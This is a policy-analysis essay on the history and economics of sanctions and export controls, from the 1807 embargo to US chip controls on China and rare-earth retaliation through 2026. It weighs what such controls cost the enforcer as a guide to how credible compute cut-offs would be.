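Congress repealed the embargo in March 1809, after about 14 months, without winning a concession from either Britain or France. Callaway, in *The Cost of Being In Between*, attributes the repeal to falling revenue and growing opposition at home. Alexander Hamilton had warned in 1794 that an embargo might drive the government to "a disgraceful retreat". Congress did keep a narrower ban on trade with the two countries. Irwin notes that a ban on imports in 1811 apparently helped persuade Britain to relax some of its rules, although Britain was also in an economic slump at the time.

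### Grain for the Soviet Union

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. On 4 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union beyond the 8 million tonnes a year that an existing agreement guaranteed. This blocked about 17 million of the 25 million tonnes that the United States had agreed to sell that year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a report to Congress. Carter pledged to continue the embargo until Moscow made a "tangible and demonstrable" move to end the occupation.

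The United States supplied 75% of the corn and 40% of the wheat traded on world markets, and the Soviet harvest had been poor, so the United States seemed to hold a chokepoint. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the American grain, but they seem to have thought this still allowed them to sell normal amounts. Argentina refused to take part. The Soviet Union replaced about half of the missing grain in the first half of 1980 and nearly all of it in the second, and may have paid up to $1 billion extra to do so. Soviet meat production fell by 2.6% that year, but record meat imports made up the difference.

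On the day Carter announced the embargo, he told the Department of Agriculture to shield farmers from its effects, according to a chronology by the agricultural economist Cochrane. The department bought grain, took over exporters' contracts and gave farmers incentives to store more of their crop. These measures added slightly more than $2 billion to the federal budget. The Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) concludes that such policies more than offset the immediate damage to farmers.

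Some of the relief came at allies' expense. The United States promoted grain sales to China, a traditional customer of Canada and Australia, and both governments reportedly resented it. In November 1980, Canada announced that it would stop limiting its grain sales to the Soviet Union.

Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the embargo. As president, he lifted it on 24 April 1981, after almost 16 months, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

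Participants in the decision disagreed about whether the embargo had failed. Reagan's agriculture secretary, John Block, wanted to end it. Opponents argued that it was ineffective and hurt American farmers more than the Soviet Union. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted to keep it. Its defenders thought it would soon become more effective, because the Soviet Union had suffered a second poor harvest and had run down its stocks. They also argued that it was a bad time to appear weak, because Soviet troops were massed on the Polish border.

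Farm politics helps explain why a president so hostile to Moscow lifted his predecessor's sanctions when he did. But it is less obvious why farmers still objected so strongly if the government had already covered their immediate losses. This may be partly because price supports did not bring back lost customers. The American share of Soviet grain imports fell from 74% in 1978–79 to under 24% in 1980–81. farmdoc daily (2018) adds that this was the fourth American embargo or moratorium on farm exports in seven years, and suggests that their effects accumulated. Farmers may also have blamed the embargo for losses caused by high interest rates and rising costs. The leaks in the embargo and the political opposition to it probably reinforced each other, since it was hard to ask farmers to sacrifice for an embargo that Argentina was undermining.

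It is hard to tell from Moscow's later choices how much the 1980 grain embargo damaged America's reputation as a supplier. In 1982 Reagan offered to sell the Soviet Union 23 million tonnes of grain with a guarantee against another embargo, and Moscow declined, possibly because it no longer trusted American promises. But *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports* (Zeimetz, 1987) also attributes the low American share of Soviet imports in later years to Soviet concern about prices and to stronger competition among exporters.

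The embargo also made later threats less believable, because Congress responded by raising the cost of carrying them out. A 1981 law required the government to pay farmers large compensation if it again singled out farm products for an embargo.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. Reagan held Moscow responsible, and on 29 December he stopped exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This held up parts for a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Newspaper reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) list three conditions for lifting the sanctions: an end to martial law, the release of political prisoners, and talks between the government, the Solidarity trade union and the Catholic Church. The administration also opposed the pipeline itself, which would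 earn Moscow foreign currency and make Europe more dependent on Soviet gas, so the sanctions were partly meant to obstruct it.

In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence, even where they had already signed contracts. Much of the cost now fell on allies. The Office of Technology Assessment cites official estimates that American companies would lose $300 million to $600 million in exports over three years, and that foreign subsidiaries and licensees could lose up to $1.6 billion. The German turbine maker AEG-Kanis had a $265 million contract, and its parent company was close to bankruptcy.

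European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. On 26 August Dresser France shipped three compressors, and Washington barred it and another French firm from buying any American goods or technology. A British company, John Brown Engineering, was about to ship turbines. Reagan's secretaries of state and commerce urged him to bar it only from American oil and gas products, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soft line on U.K. firm urged*. Washington did not want to hurt its allies very much, and it soon applied this lighter penalty to most of the offenders.

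The allies also thought Washington was asking them for a sacrifice it would not make itself. Reagan had just lifted the grain embargo, which affected American farmers, and now wanted Europeans to give up equipment sales. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, argues that this unwillingness to bear the cost undermined American credibility. West Germany also had a grievance from 1962, when the United States asked its allies to stop selling pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. West German firms gave up $28 million in contracts, while British and Italian firms kept selling. The Soviet Union learned to make the pipe itself and finished the pipeline slightly late.

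Reagan lifted the gas pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than eleven months after imposing the first of them. The allies had agreed to study common policies on credit, energy and strategic exports. In *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982), written on 12 November, he called the agreement "a victory for the Western Alliance". President François Mitterrand said France had no part in it, according to NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord*.

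The timing fits the dispute with U.S. allies better than it fits events in Poland, because the sanctions ended when the United States had an agreement that let it stop punishing them. Poland's government did release Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, that same week, so Reagan could have cited some progress on one of his conditions, but martial law was still in force.

Some in the administration believed the sanctions had at least delayed the pipeline. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was hard to establish because large Soviet projects often ran late. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* also predicted that Moscow could begin the new deliveries through existing lines.

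American companies lost business they did not expect to recover. Caterpillar had 85% of the Soviet market for pipelaying machines and Komatsu of Japan had 15% before the United States first restricted such exports in 1978. Caterpillar said that by 1983 those shares had reversed.

### Rusal

On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury blacklisted Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer, because the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled it. This was part of a package covering seven oligarchs and twelve of their companies, according to *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities in Response to Worldwide Malign*. The Treasury objected to Russia's occupation of Crimea and its support for the Syrian government, among other things.

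Rusal made more than 5% of the world's new aluminium, and the price jumped by 20% after the United States sanctioned the company, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2019). The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, later told Congress that it had issued temporary licences to prevent the imminent closure of Rusal subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden and elsewhere. European governments lobbied for relief. Ireland wanted to protect 600 jobs at an alumina refinery, according to The Moscow Times' *US to Lift Sanctions From Aluminium Giant Rusal* (2018).

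On 23 April, 17 days after the announcement, the Treasury indicated that it could lift the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control (Interfax, *U.S. Treasury may lift sanctions from Rusal if Deripaska gives up control*). It also postponed enforcement while the two sides negotiated. In December they reached a deal under which Deripaska would cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from 70% to 44.95% (Reed Smith, *OFAC Announces Its Intention To Remove Sanctions On Rusal*, 2019). The companies also agreed to restructure their boards and submit to continuing audits. Aluminium fell on the news to $1,911 a tonne, its lowest price since August 2017 (Devitt and Layne, Reuters, 2018).

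The sanctions ended on 27 January 2019, after less than ten months. Their success depends on which demand one counts. Deripaska gave up majority ownership, which is more than the United States got from Britain in 1809 or from Moscow in 1981 and 1982. But Russia kept Crimea, and some of the shares went to VTB, a Russian state bank. BOFIT (2019) doubted that the sale had loosened the companies' ties to the Russian government. Many in Congress agreed, and the House voted heavily against lifting the sanctions. In the Senate, 57 members also opposed lifting them, three short of the 60 they needed.

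The Treasury had probably settled on a demand that it could win without intolerable harm to its own country. A company can change its owners and directors, but it can't change its government's foreign policy. A safety rule that a developer can satisfy by itself, such as admitting inspectors, has the same advantage.

### European measures against Russian energy

According to the European Commission, Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports and 27% of its oil imports when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU wanted Russia to end the war, but it also tried to reduce the money Russia had to fight it, which is a form of denial.

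The EU banned fuels roughly in the order in which it could replace them. In April 2022 it agreed to stop importing coal from August. In June it agreed to ban seaborne crude oil from 5 December and refined products from 5 February 2023, giving refiners six to eight months to find other suppliers. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are landlocked and depended on a Soviet-era pipeline, so the EU let them keep importing oil through it. EU sanctions require unanimity, and Hungary would not have accepted the ban without this exemption.

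European companies also insured and carried much of the Russian oil that went to other countries. From December 2022, the EU and its G7 partners let these companies continue only if the oil sold for $60 a barrel or less. The governments hoped to lower Russia's income without taking its oil off the world market, which would have raised prices for everyone. India, which had bought little Russian oil before the war, became one of the largest buyers.

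Gas was harder to replace, and the EU did not ban Russian pipeline gas in 2022. Russia cut deliveries itself, and in August the European wholesale price rose above €300 a megawatt-hour, compared with about €20 in early 2021. Russia may have been retaliating for sanctions, but it had begun holding back gas before the invasion, so it is debatable how much of the increase was a cost of sanctions. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found that EU governments had earmarked more than €500 billion since September 2021 to protect households and companies from high energy prices.

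By 2024 Russia's share of the EU's gas imports had fallen to about 19%, with Norway and the United States supplying much of the rest. The EU legislated to end the trade only after that, in a regulation adopted in January 2026, nearly four years into Russia's war in Ukraine. The regulation bans liquefied gas under long-term contracts from 1 January 2027 and pipeline gas from autumn 2027, though the Commission can suspend the ban briefly in a supply emergency. Hungary and Slovakia could not block the regulation because it needed only a qualified majority.

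### Why some measures lasted

| Measure | Time in force | Relief for the losers | Role of allies | Concessions by the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo of 1807 | 14 months | Very little | None | None |
| Grain, 1980–81 | Almost 16 months | Over $2 billion in farm support | Partial help, which faded | None |
| Gas pipeline, 1981–82 | Under 11 months | Lighter penalties for some firms | Open defiance | Little or none |
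| Rusal, 2018–19 | Under 10 months | Temporary licences and postponements | Lobbying for relief | New ownership and audits |
| Russian energy, from 2022 | Still expanding in January 2026 | Exemptions, delays and large subsidies | Shared costs within the EU and G7 | No withdrawal from Ukraine |

The total cost of sanctions is a poor predictor of how long a government will maintain them. The Soviet Union bought only 2% of American exports in 1979, including grain, yet the grain embargo lasted barely longer than the embargo of 1807, which cost the United States about 5% of national product. The European Union accepted much larger losses than Carter did and kept adding restrictions.

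Europeans also had far more at stake. The war was on the EU's border, and several members feared that Russia might attack them next. Few American farmers or European turbine makers probably felt as threatened by events in Afghanistan or Poland. Such stakes can make a high enforcement cost worth bearing. But the EU is unlikely to have expected a quick Russian withdrawal, so it probably persisted largely because it valued denying Russia resources. A government that only wanted to enforce an inspection rule would lack that motive.

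Compensating farmers did not keep the grain embargo in place. Price supports covered their losses for the season, but neither farmers nor Caterpillar could be sure of ever getting their customers back. Chip suppliers would have the same fear about China, so paying them for a year's lost sales might not end their opposition. The EU faced a different problem because its losses were spread across almost everyone who paid an energy bill, and it could deal with the most exposed governments by exempting them.

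Other suppliers weakened the grain embargo but strengthened the European measures. As Argentina sold more grain to Moscow, the embargo hurt the Soviet Union less and America's market share more. In Europe, each new gas terminal and supply contract made it cheaper to refuse Russian gas. Delay therefore tends to weaken an enforcer that is giving up customers and to strengthen one that is replacing a supplier. An enforcer of chip rules would be in both positions, so it would want to act after it had found other sources of rare earths but before the target had built up its own chip industry.

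Allies helped most when they had a say in the sanctions. EU members negotiated their own exemptions, whereas Reagan imposed the June 1982 rules on allied companies whose governments had approved their contracts. An American cut-off that relied on Dutch machines or Korean memory could meet the same resistance as the 1982 rules if Washington decided on it alone.

These comparisons can suggest explanations but can't test them. Only the European measures lasted, and they differ from the other four cases in almost every respect, so we can't tell whether they lasted because of the high stakes, the subsidies, the new suppliers or the shared costs. This section also covers only sanctions whose costs were easy to see, so it leaves out cheap ones and expensive ones that a government considered but never imposed. In January 1982, for example, officials told Congress that the Reagan administration had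 rejected a second grain embargo, over Poland, because the Soviet Union could buy grain elsewhere. By then the new law would also have required the government to compensate farmers.

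## Measured costs to the countries that impose controls

The cost of a cut-off to the enforcer is the difference between what its companies earned and what they would have earned otherwise. The second figure can't be observed, so economists estimate the cost from share prices around the announcement, from the later accounts of affected and unaffected companies, or from models of the trade that would have taken place. Companies also report some of their losses to investors. The resulting figures differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

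### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper, examines American companies whose Chinese customers had been added to a US export control list. The most important such list is the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on it, and officials usually start from a presumption of refusal.

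They began with an event study, which uses share prices to measure how investors react to news. They used prices from 150 to 50 days before each announcement to estimate how each supplier's shares normally moved with the wider market. From this they predicted how the shares should have moved around the announcement, and they treated any shortfall as the effect of the listing. Across 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers, shares fell about 2.5% short of the prediction within 20 days, with most of the drop in the first few days. The average loss in market value was $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total.

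The $130 billion is investors' estimate of all the future profit the suppliers would lose, so it isn't comparable to one year's sales. It could be too low if investors expected some listings and sold beforehand. It could also be too high, because Crosignani and colleagues appear to have applied the average percentage fall to the average company's market value, which overstates the total if the largest suppliers fell by less than 2.5%. The fall may also reflect investors' expectations of more controls or Chinese retaliation, as well as the loss of one customer.

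The companies' accounts provide a second measure. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. Relative to those companies, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks gave them fewer term loans and charged them higher interest. Their capital expenditure did not fall significantly, but capital expenditure excludes most research spending.

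This comparison misses any harm that both groups suffer, such as a general Chinese move away from American suppliers. It exaggerates the loss if the unaffected companies picked up the affected ones' business. The sample is also biased towards larger losses. Where a customer appeared on the lists several times, the researchers kept a supplier only if the first listing had caused the sharpest fall in its share price. This removed 17 of the 156 suppliers, and the researchers report similar but noisier results with all 156 included.

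In the three years after a listing, the suppliers gained no significant number of new customers in the United States, and their sales networks did not shift towards allied countries in Asia or Europe. They also lost Chinese customers that Washington had not targeted. Terminations of relationships with these customers rose by 50% to 75%, and new relationships with Chinese customers fell by 60% to 68%. Suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would be listed later or would pass goods on to a listed one, which could make the supplier liable.

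These spillovers raise doubts about the narrow cut-offs that looked credible in the bargaining examples. A government that cuts off one developer may find that its suppliers lose other customers in the developer's country as well as that developer's orders. Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, found similar spillovers after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American companies exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

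### Friendly fire

Trade models cover whole economies instead of a sample of listed companies. In *Friendly fire*, Crozet and Hinz (2020) used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the barriers between them. They predicted what Russia and 37 sanctioning countries would have exported if the conflict over Ukraine had not begun in 2014, then subtracted actual exports.

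By the end of 2015, Russia had lost $53 billion in exports, or 7.4% of the predicted total. The sanctioning countries had lost $42 billion, about 44% of the combined loss. But their economies made up more than half of world output, and $42 billion was only 0.3% of their exports. As a share of exports, Russia's loss was about 25 times as large.

Russia's retaliatory ban on Western food explains little of the Western loss. In an earlier version of the paper, Crozet and Hinz (2017) attributed only 9% of it to the banned products. Most of the rest was "friendly fire", damage that the sanctioning countries did to themselves. In French customs records, goods whose sellers rely heavily on bank guarantees suffered most, while recognisably French brands did no worse than other products. This suggests that financial sanctions and the growing risk of doing business in Russia made it harder for exporters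 to be sure of payment, and that Russian consumers' tastes had not changed much.

French exporters had as much trouble finding new markets as the American suppliers did. Crozet and Hinz report in a VoxEU column that companies that had sold only unbanned products to Russia ended up exporting 12% less in total than comparable firms. For companies directly exposed to the food ban, the gap was 24%.

These estimates are a weak guide to a chip cut-off mainly because they exclude the goods the West itself prohibited, including arms, dual-use products and energy equipment. Trade in some of these is too irregular to model well. The $42 billion therefore covers only lost exports of goods the West did not prohibit. It also counts the full value of those exports, which is more than a country loses if the workers and materials can go to other uses.

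Some firms can suffer severe losses even when the average loss is small. Basker and Kamal (2025), in *Food Fight*, found that the American food exporters most reliant on Russia were significantly less likely to survive after the Russian ban. Among survivors, each standard deviation of extra exposure reduced revenue by 19%, although the damage had faded within five years. None of these studies measures the loss of a vital import, which is what a Chinese rare-earth embargo would cause.

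### How coalitions divide the burden

A few countries bore most of the Western loss. In the VoxEU column, which uses earlier estimates, Germany alone accounted for 27% of the trade lost worldwide and the United States for 0.4%. So the United States could press for tougher measures against Russia at very little cost to American exporters.

*Brothers in arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2024) simulates different coalitions against Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014, using a trade model that includes the goods companies buy from one another. Adding members always increases the harm to the target, but the effect on the members' own losses depends on how strict the sanctions are and which industries they cover. *Coalitions for Sanctions Heighten Costs for Russia*, also by Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, finds that acting together reduced members' losses from the sanctions on Russia, though the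 Baltic states still had relatively heavy losses.

They also calculated that evening out the burden would take transfers of $4.8 billion for the Russian sanctions and $591 million for the Iranian ones, according to the German science news service idw. The United States would pay about $4.4 billion of the combined total, or roughly four-fifths. These are small sums for a coalition that includes most of the world's richest countries. But no fund exists to make such transfers, so a government deciding whether to join has to consider the losses it would bear without compensation.

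With compute, the United States would lose most of the direct sales, because American companies design nearly all AI chips. The chipmaking tool industry is more evenly spread. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives the American share of its value added as 41%, with Europe and Japan at 24% each. A coalition restricting tools would therefore need companies in all three places to give up sales.

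Washington would also have to ask allies to give up extra revenue. Crosignani and colleagues found that when Washington put a Chinese company on an export control list, the company's existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries. ASML, for example, sold more lithography machines to Chinese companies for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

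### What chip companies have reported

Company filings are more recent than any of these studies. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed for China. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s, was unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Adding the last two figures would overstate the loss, because a chip that Nvidia made and couldn't sell may appear in both.

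The US government began issuing licences for H20 sales to China in July 2025, but Nvidia's sales there did not recover. Fortune (2025) reported that the company earned nothing from H20s in China that quarter. It did sell some of the stock elsewhere. By 26 October it had made only about $50 million under the licences, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). In August, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese market at $50 billion for the year if the company could offer competitive products. Huang wanted the controls relaxed, and his estimate assumes that the Chinese government would have let its companies buy those products.

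Nvidia has since done well without China. Its revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier. It forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If the contract manufacturers that make Nvidia's chips are already at full capacity, the company may be losing hardly any sales because of the controls.

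Further denial costs a company little if it already expects no sales in China. But to use the controls as a coercive threat, Washington would first have to let sales resume so that it had something to cut off, and carrying out the threat would then cost the company that revenue.

Toolmakers have depended on China more heavily. According to their annual reports, China provided 42% of Lam Research's revenue and 37% of Applied Materials' in fiscal 2024, and 36% of ASML's in calendar 2024. Those shares were unusually high, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up before further restrictions. Lam's experience also suggests caution about forecasts of losses. In October 2022, it told investors that the new controls would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. By fiscal 2024, it was selling more in China than before the controls, and much of what it sold there was equipment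 for making older kinds of chips.

The newest estimates concern a Commerce Department rule, released on 19 November 2026, that treats remote use of powerful AI chips as an export. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule's release, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news item *SemiAnalysis* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis on 4 December, also describes halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and suspended bank loans, and estimates the value affected at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

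The two SemiAnalysis figures probably overlap, since a cancelled cloud contract often means a cancelled order for servers. The cloud figure covers barely two weeks, and a data-centre operator that loses a Chinese tenant may find a replacement. Much of the loss falls outside the United States, on Southeast Asian operators and their lenders, who had no say in the rule.

### Chinese suppliers behind the controls

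Competitors that grow during a cut-off remain after it ends, even though the lost sales stop growing. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number of suppliers overall. That number doesn't measure whether the new suppliers were as good.

The best evidence that controls speed up Chinese innovation comes from an older set of American controls. In 2006 officials proposed restricting 77 categories of goods that the Chinese military could use. They dropped 18 after a review and restricted the rest in June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

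The first group's imports of the restricted goods from all foreign sources fell by 55%, so other countries did not fill the gap. Its research spending rose by 49% and its patent applications by 41%, relative to the second group. Chinese companies that had supplied the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies.

Many people argue that China would have built its own chips anyway. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015, well before the American chip controls of 2022. The comparison with dropped goods partly addresses this objection, because a general push for self-reliance would have affected both groups of goods. But officials decided what to drop mainly by military usefulness, so Beijing may have had its own reasons to push harder on the goods that stayed on the list.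 The increase in innovation came mostly from companies the state did not own, though, which looks more like customers coping with a lost supplier than a government plan.

Events in 2026 seem to favour the sceptics. In January the United States opened the way for sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. Beijing reportedly made some purchases conditional on buying Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and warned companies against foreign chips they did not strictly need. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that reopening sales did not appear to alter China's drive for its own chips. But sales reopened after years of restrictions, and a buyer that Washington has cut off before has good reason to keep a second supplier. The drive could therefore have continued even if the controls had caused much of it.

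Beijing would probably have paid for chip factories without the controls, but the controls gave those factories customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that this captive market gave Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon sales volumes that subsidies alone could not. Castellano forecasts 9 to 10 million Chinese AI processors a year by 2030, although limited manufacturing capacity and the difficulty of switching from Nvidia's software could lower that number.

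Controls on chipmaking tools have the opposite effect, because they make Chinese processors harder to manufacture. Tang and Tran cite estimates that the H200 policy would have let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. In reply to Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors, CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts that American companies lose sales but argues that their position relative to competitors matters more. On that view, the serious danger is a foreign supplier that undercuts the controls and helps China reach the frontier sooner.

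CEPA, a Washington think tank, blames tighter export controls in the 1980s for driving American machine-tool makers out of business. That explanation is disputable because the companies also faced strong Japanese competitors and an expensive dollar.

Threats to cut off computing power are less credible if cut-offs create rivals, because the enforcer gives up future leverage each time it acts and the target can expect some reluctance. If the rivals would emerge anyway, the enforcer's leverage will shrink whether or not it acts, so holding back preserves little. A threat alone may also prompt a buyer to find other suppliers. The enforcer then loses some leverage even if it backs down, so that loss is no reason to back down.

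### Small for a country, large for a company

The same loss is much larger relative to Nvidia's business than to the American economy. The table uses a figure of roughly $30 trillion a year for American national income. The $70 billion is the list-price value of what Chinese customers had expressed interest in buying, according to a November 2026 Reuters report that Castellano cites. They had not placed orders, and the calculation treats the sum as one year's purchases.

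| Forgone sales | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Share of US national income |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion of H20s, quarter to April 2025 | 6% | 0.03% |
| $50 billion, Huang's estimate for 2025 | 23% | 0.2% |
| $70 billion of Chinese interest, November 2026 | 19% | 0.2% |

The revenue shares are based on Nvidia's quarterly results, which add up to revenue of about $216 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026 and about $362 billion in the four quarters to October 2026. The income shares are on the high side because part of every sale pays for Taiwanese manufacturing and Korean memory.

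Spread over the population, $50 billion is about $150 per American, which hardly anyone would campaign over. But Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net income in its latest quarter. At that rate, $50 billion of sales would bring it $28 billion in profit, and it would be worth spending up to $280 million a year on lobbying that raised the chance of those sales by one percentage point. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake often out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake. The credibility condition depends on the enforcement cost as the government perceives it, and a government that hears mainly from those who lose from the controls will perceive a cost well above 0.2% of national income.

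The government can lose revenue too. If the 25% tariff on H200s applied to all $50 billion of sales, a cut-off would cost the US Treasury up to $12.5 billion a year.

Concentrated losses don't always stop a government from tightening controls. Washington tightened its rules again in November 2026, and Nvidia's booming sales elsewhere may have made its losses easier to ignore. A toolmaker that earns a third of its revenue in China would find losing those sales harder to absorb, and its government might too. ASML's Chinese sales in 2024 came to about €10 billion, or 0.9% of Dutch national income. Relative to the size of the economy, that is about five times what the United States would lose by Huang's estimate.

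## Chip threats between the United States and China, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2025, the United States imposed four restrictions on Chinese access to American technology and then lifted or suspended each within about three months. The Netherlands did much the same in 2025 with a Chinese-owned chipmaker. Lobbying played some part in these reversals, but in 2025 Chinese retaliation probably mattered more. In November 2026 the United States added a restriction on renting AI chips abroad, which was still in force in early December.

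### ZTE

The episode most like the enforcement of a safety rule was the ZTE case, which did not involve AI. In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion. The US Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year ban on buying American goods, but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept its promises. In April 2018 the department activated the ban after concluding that ZTE had paid full bonuses to employees it had promised to discipline, and had lied about it.

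Within four weeks ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. American suppliers suffered too. Acacia, an optical component maker that had earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE, lost more than a third of its market value in a day. On 13 May President Trump wrote that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business because too many Chinese jobs had gone. He later said that Xi had asked him to look into it. He also mentioned ZTE's purchases from American companies and the trade deal he was negotiating with Beijing.

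Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted ten years of oversight by compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department. It also put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. The ban ended in July. The Senate had voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored it, but Congress dropped that provision from the final version.

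The ban on ZTE was among the more successful cut-offs on record at enforcing a rule, although the United States retreated on the punishment by lifting the ban after three months instead of seven years. The company's survival was at stake, whereas American suppliers stood to lose about $2.3 billion in sales a year, or about 0.01 percent of national income. ZTE, like Rusal, could also meet the demands on its own. China had some ways to retaliate, including its pending review of a takeover by the American chip designer Qualcomm, but Xi's appeal explains the timing of the relief better than retaliation or suppliers' complaints do.

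### The H20 and the H200

By 2025 China could reply more strongly by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the powerful magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machinery. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. As a result, Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May.

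The United States was tightening its own controls at the same time. In April it began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 processor to China, and in late May it told the three main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences too. Negotiators met in London in June, and China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences. In early July the United States withdrew the software requirement. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20.

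American officials gave different accounts of the H20 decision. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told senators in June that the United States had not traded chips for rare earths, but in July he described the H20 controls as "a negotiating chip". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also linked the decision to the agreement on magnets. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before the announcement, after months of arguing that the controls were helping Huawei. Retaliation and lobbying both favoured the same decision, so the timing can't show which mattered more. The cause is clearer in the software case, because that relief followed directly from the London talks.

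Nvidia's sales still did not recover. Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. The same thing happened with the more powerful H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), exporters had to certify that US supply was sufficient, have the chips tested in the United States, and check who the customers were and who could use the chips remotely. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Chinese customs was still blocking them in September, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

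Washington gains no leverage by threatening to withhold the H200 while Beijing is keeping its own companies from buying it. But Chinese developers went on renting Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected strongly when Washington moved to stop them. A plausible reason is that imported chips take sales from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers more visibly than chips rented abroad do. If so, access to rented computing power may now give Washington more leverage over China than chip exports do.

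### The affiliates rule and China's October controls

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This "affiliates rule" would have stopped a listed company from buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls. From December, foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China would also have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. The design closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

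Trump replied by threatening an extra 100% tariff, but on 30 October he and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea. China suspended its October controls for a year and resumed buying American soybeans. The United States lowered some tariffs, and the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), suspended the affiliates rule until November 2026. China won these concessions before the broadest of its new controls were due to take effect.

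China's threat to restrict rare-earth exports was easy to believe because China would have lost little revenue by carrying it out. Its exports of rare-earth metals and compounds were worth about $500 million in 2024, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese market for the company's chips at $50 billion a year. Withholding rare earths may therefore do far more damage per dollar of lost sales than withholding chips.

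China also has to worry that embargoes will encourage rival producers. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New mines and magnet factories take years to build, so the deal did little to help the American position in October, but each further Chinese embargo strengthens the case for building more. Beijing kept some leverage in the truce, because the licensing system it had introduced in April stayed in place.

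### Nexperia

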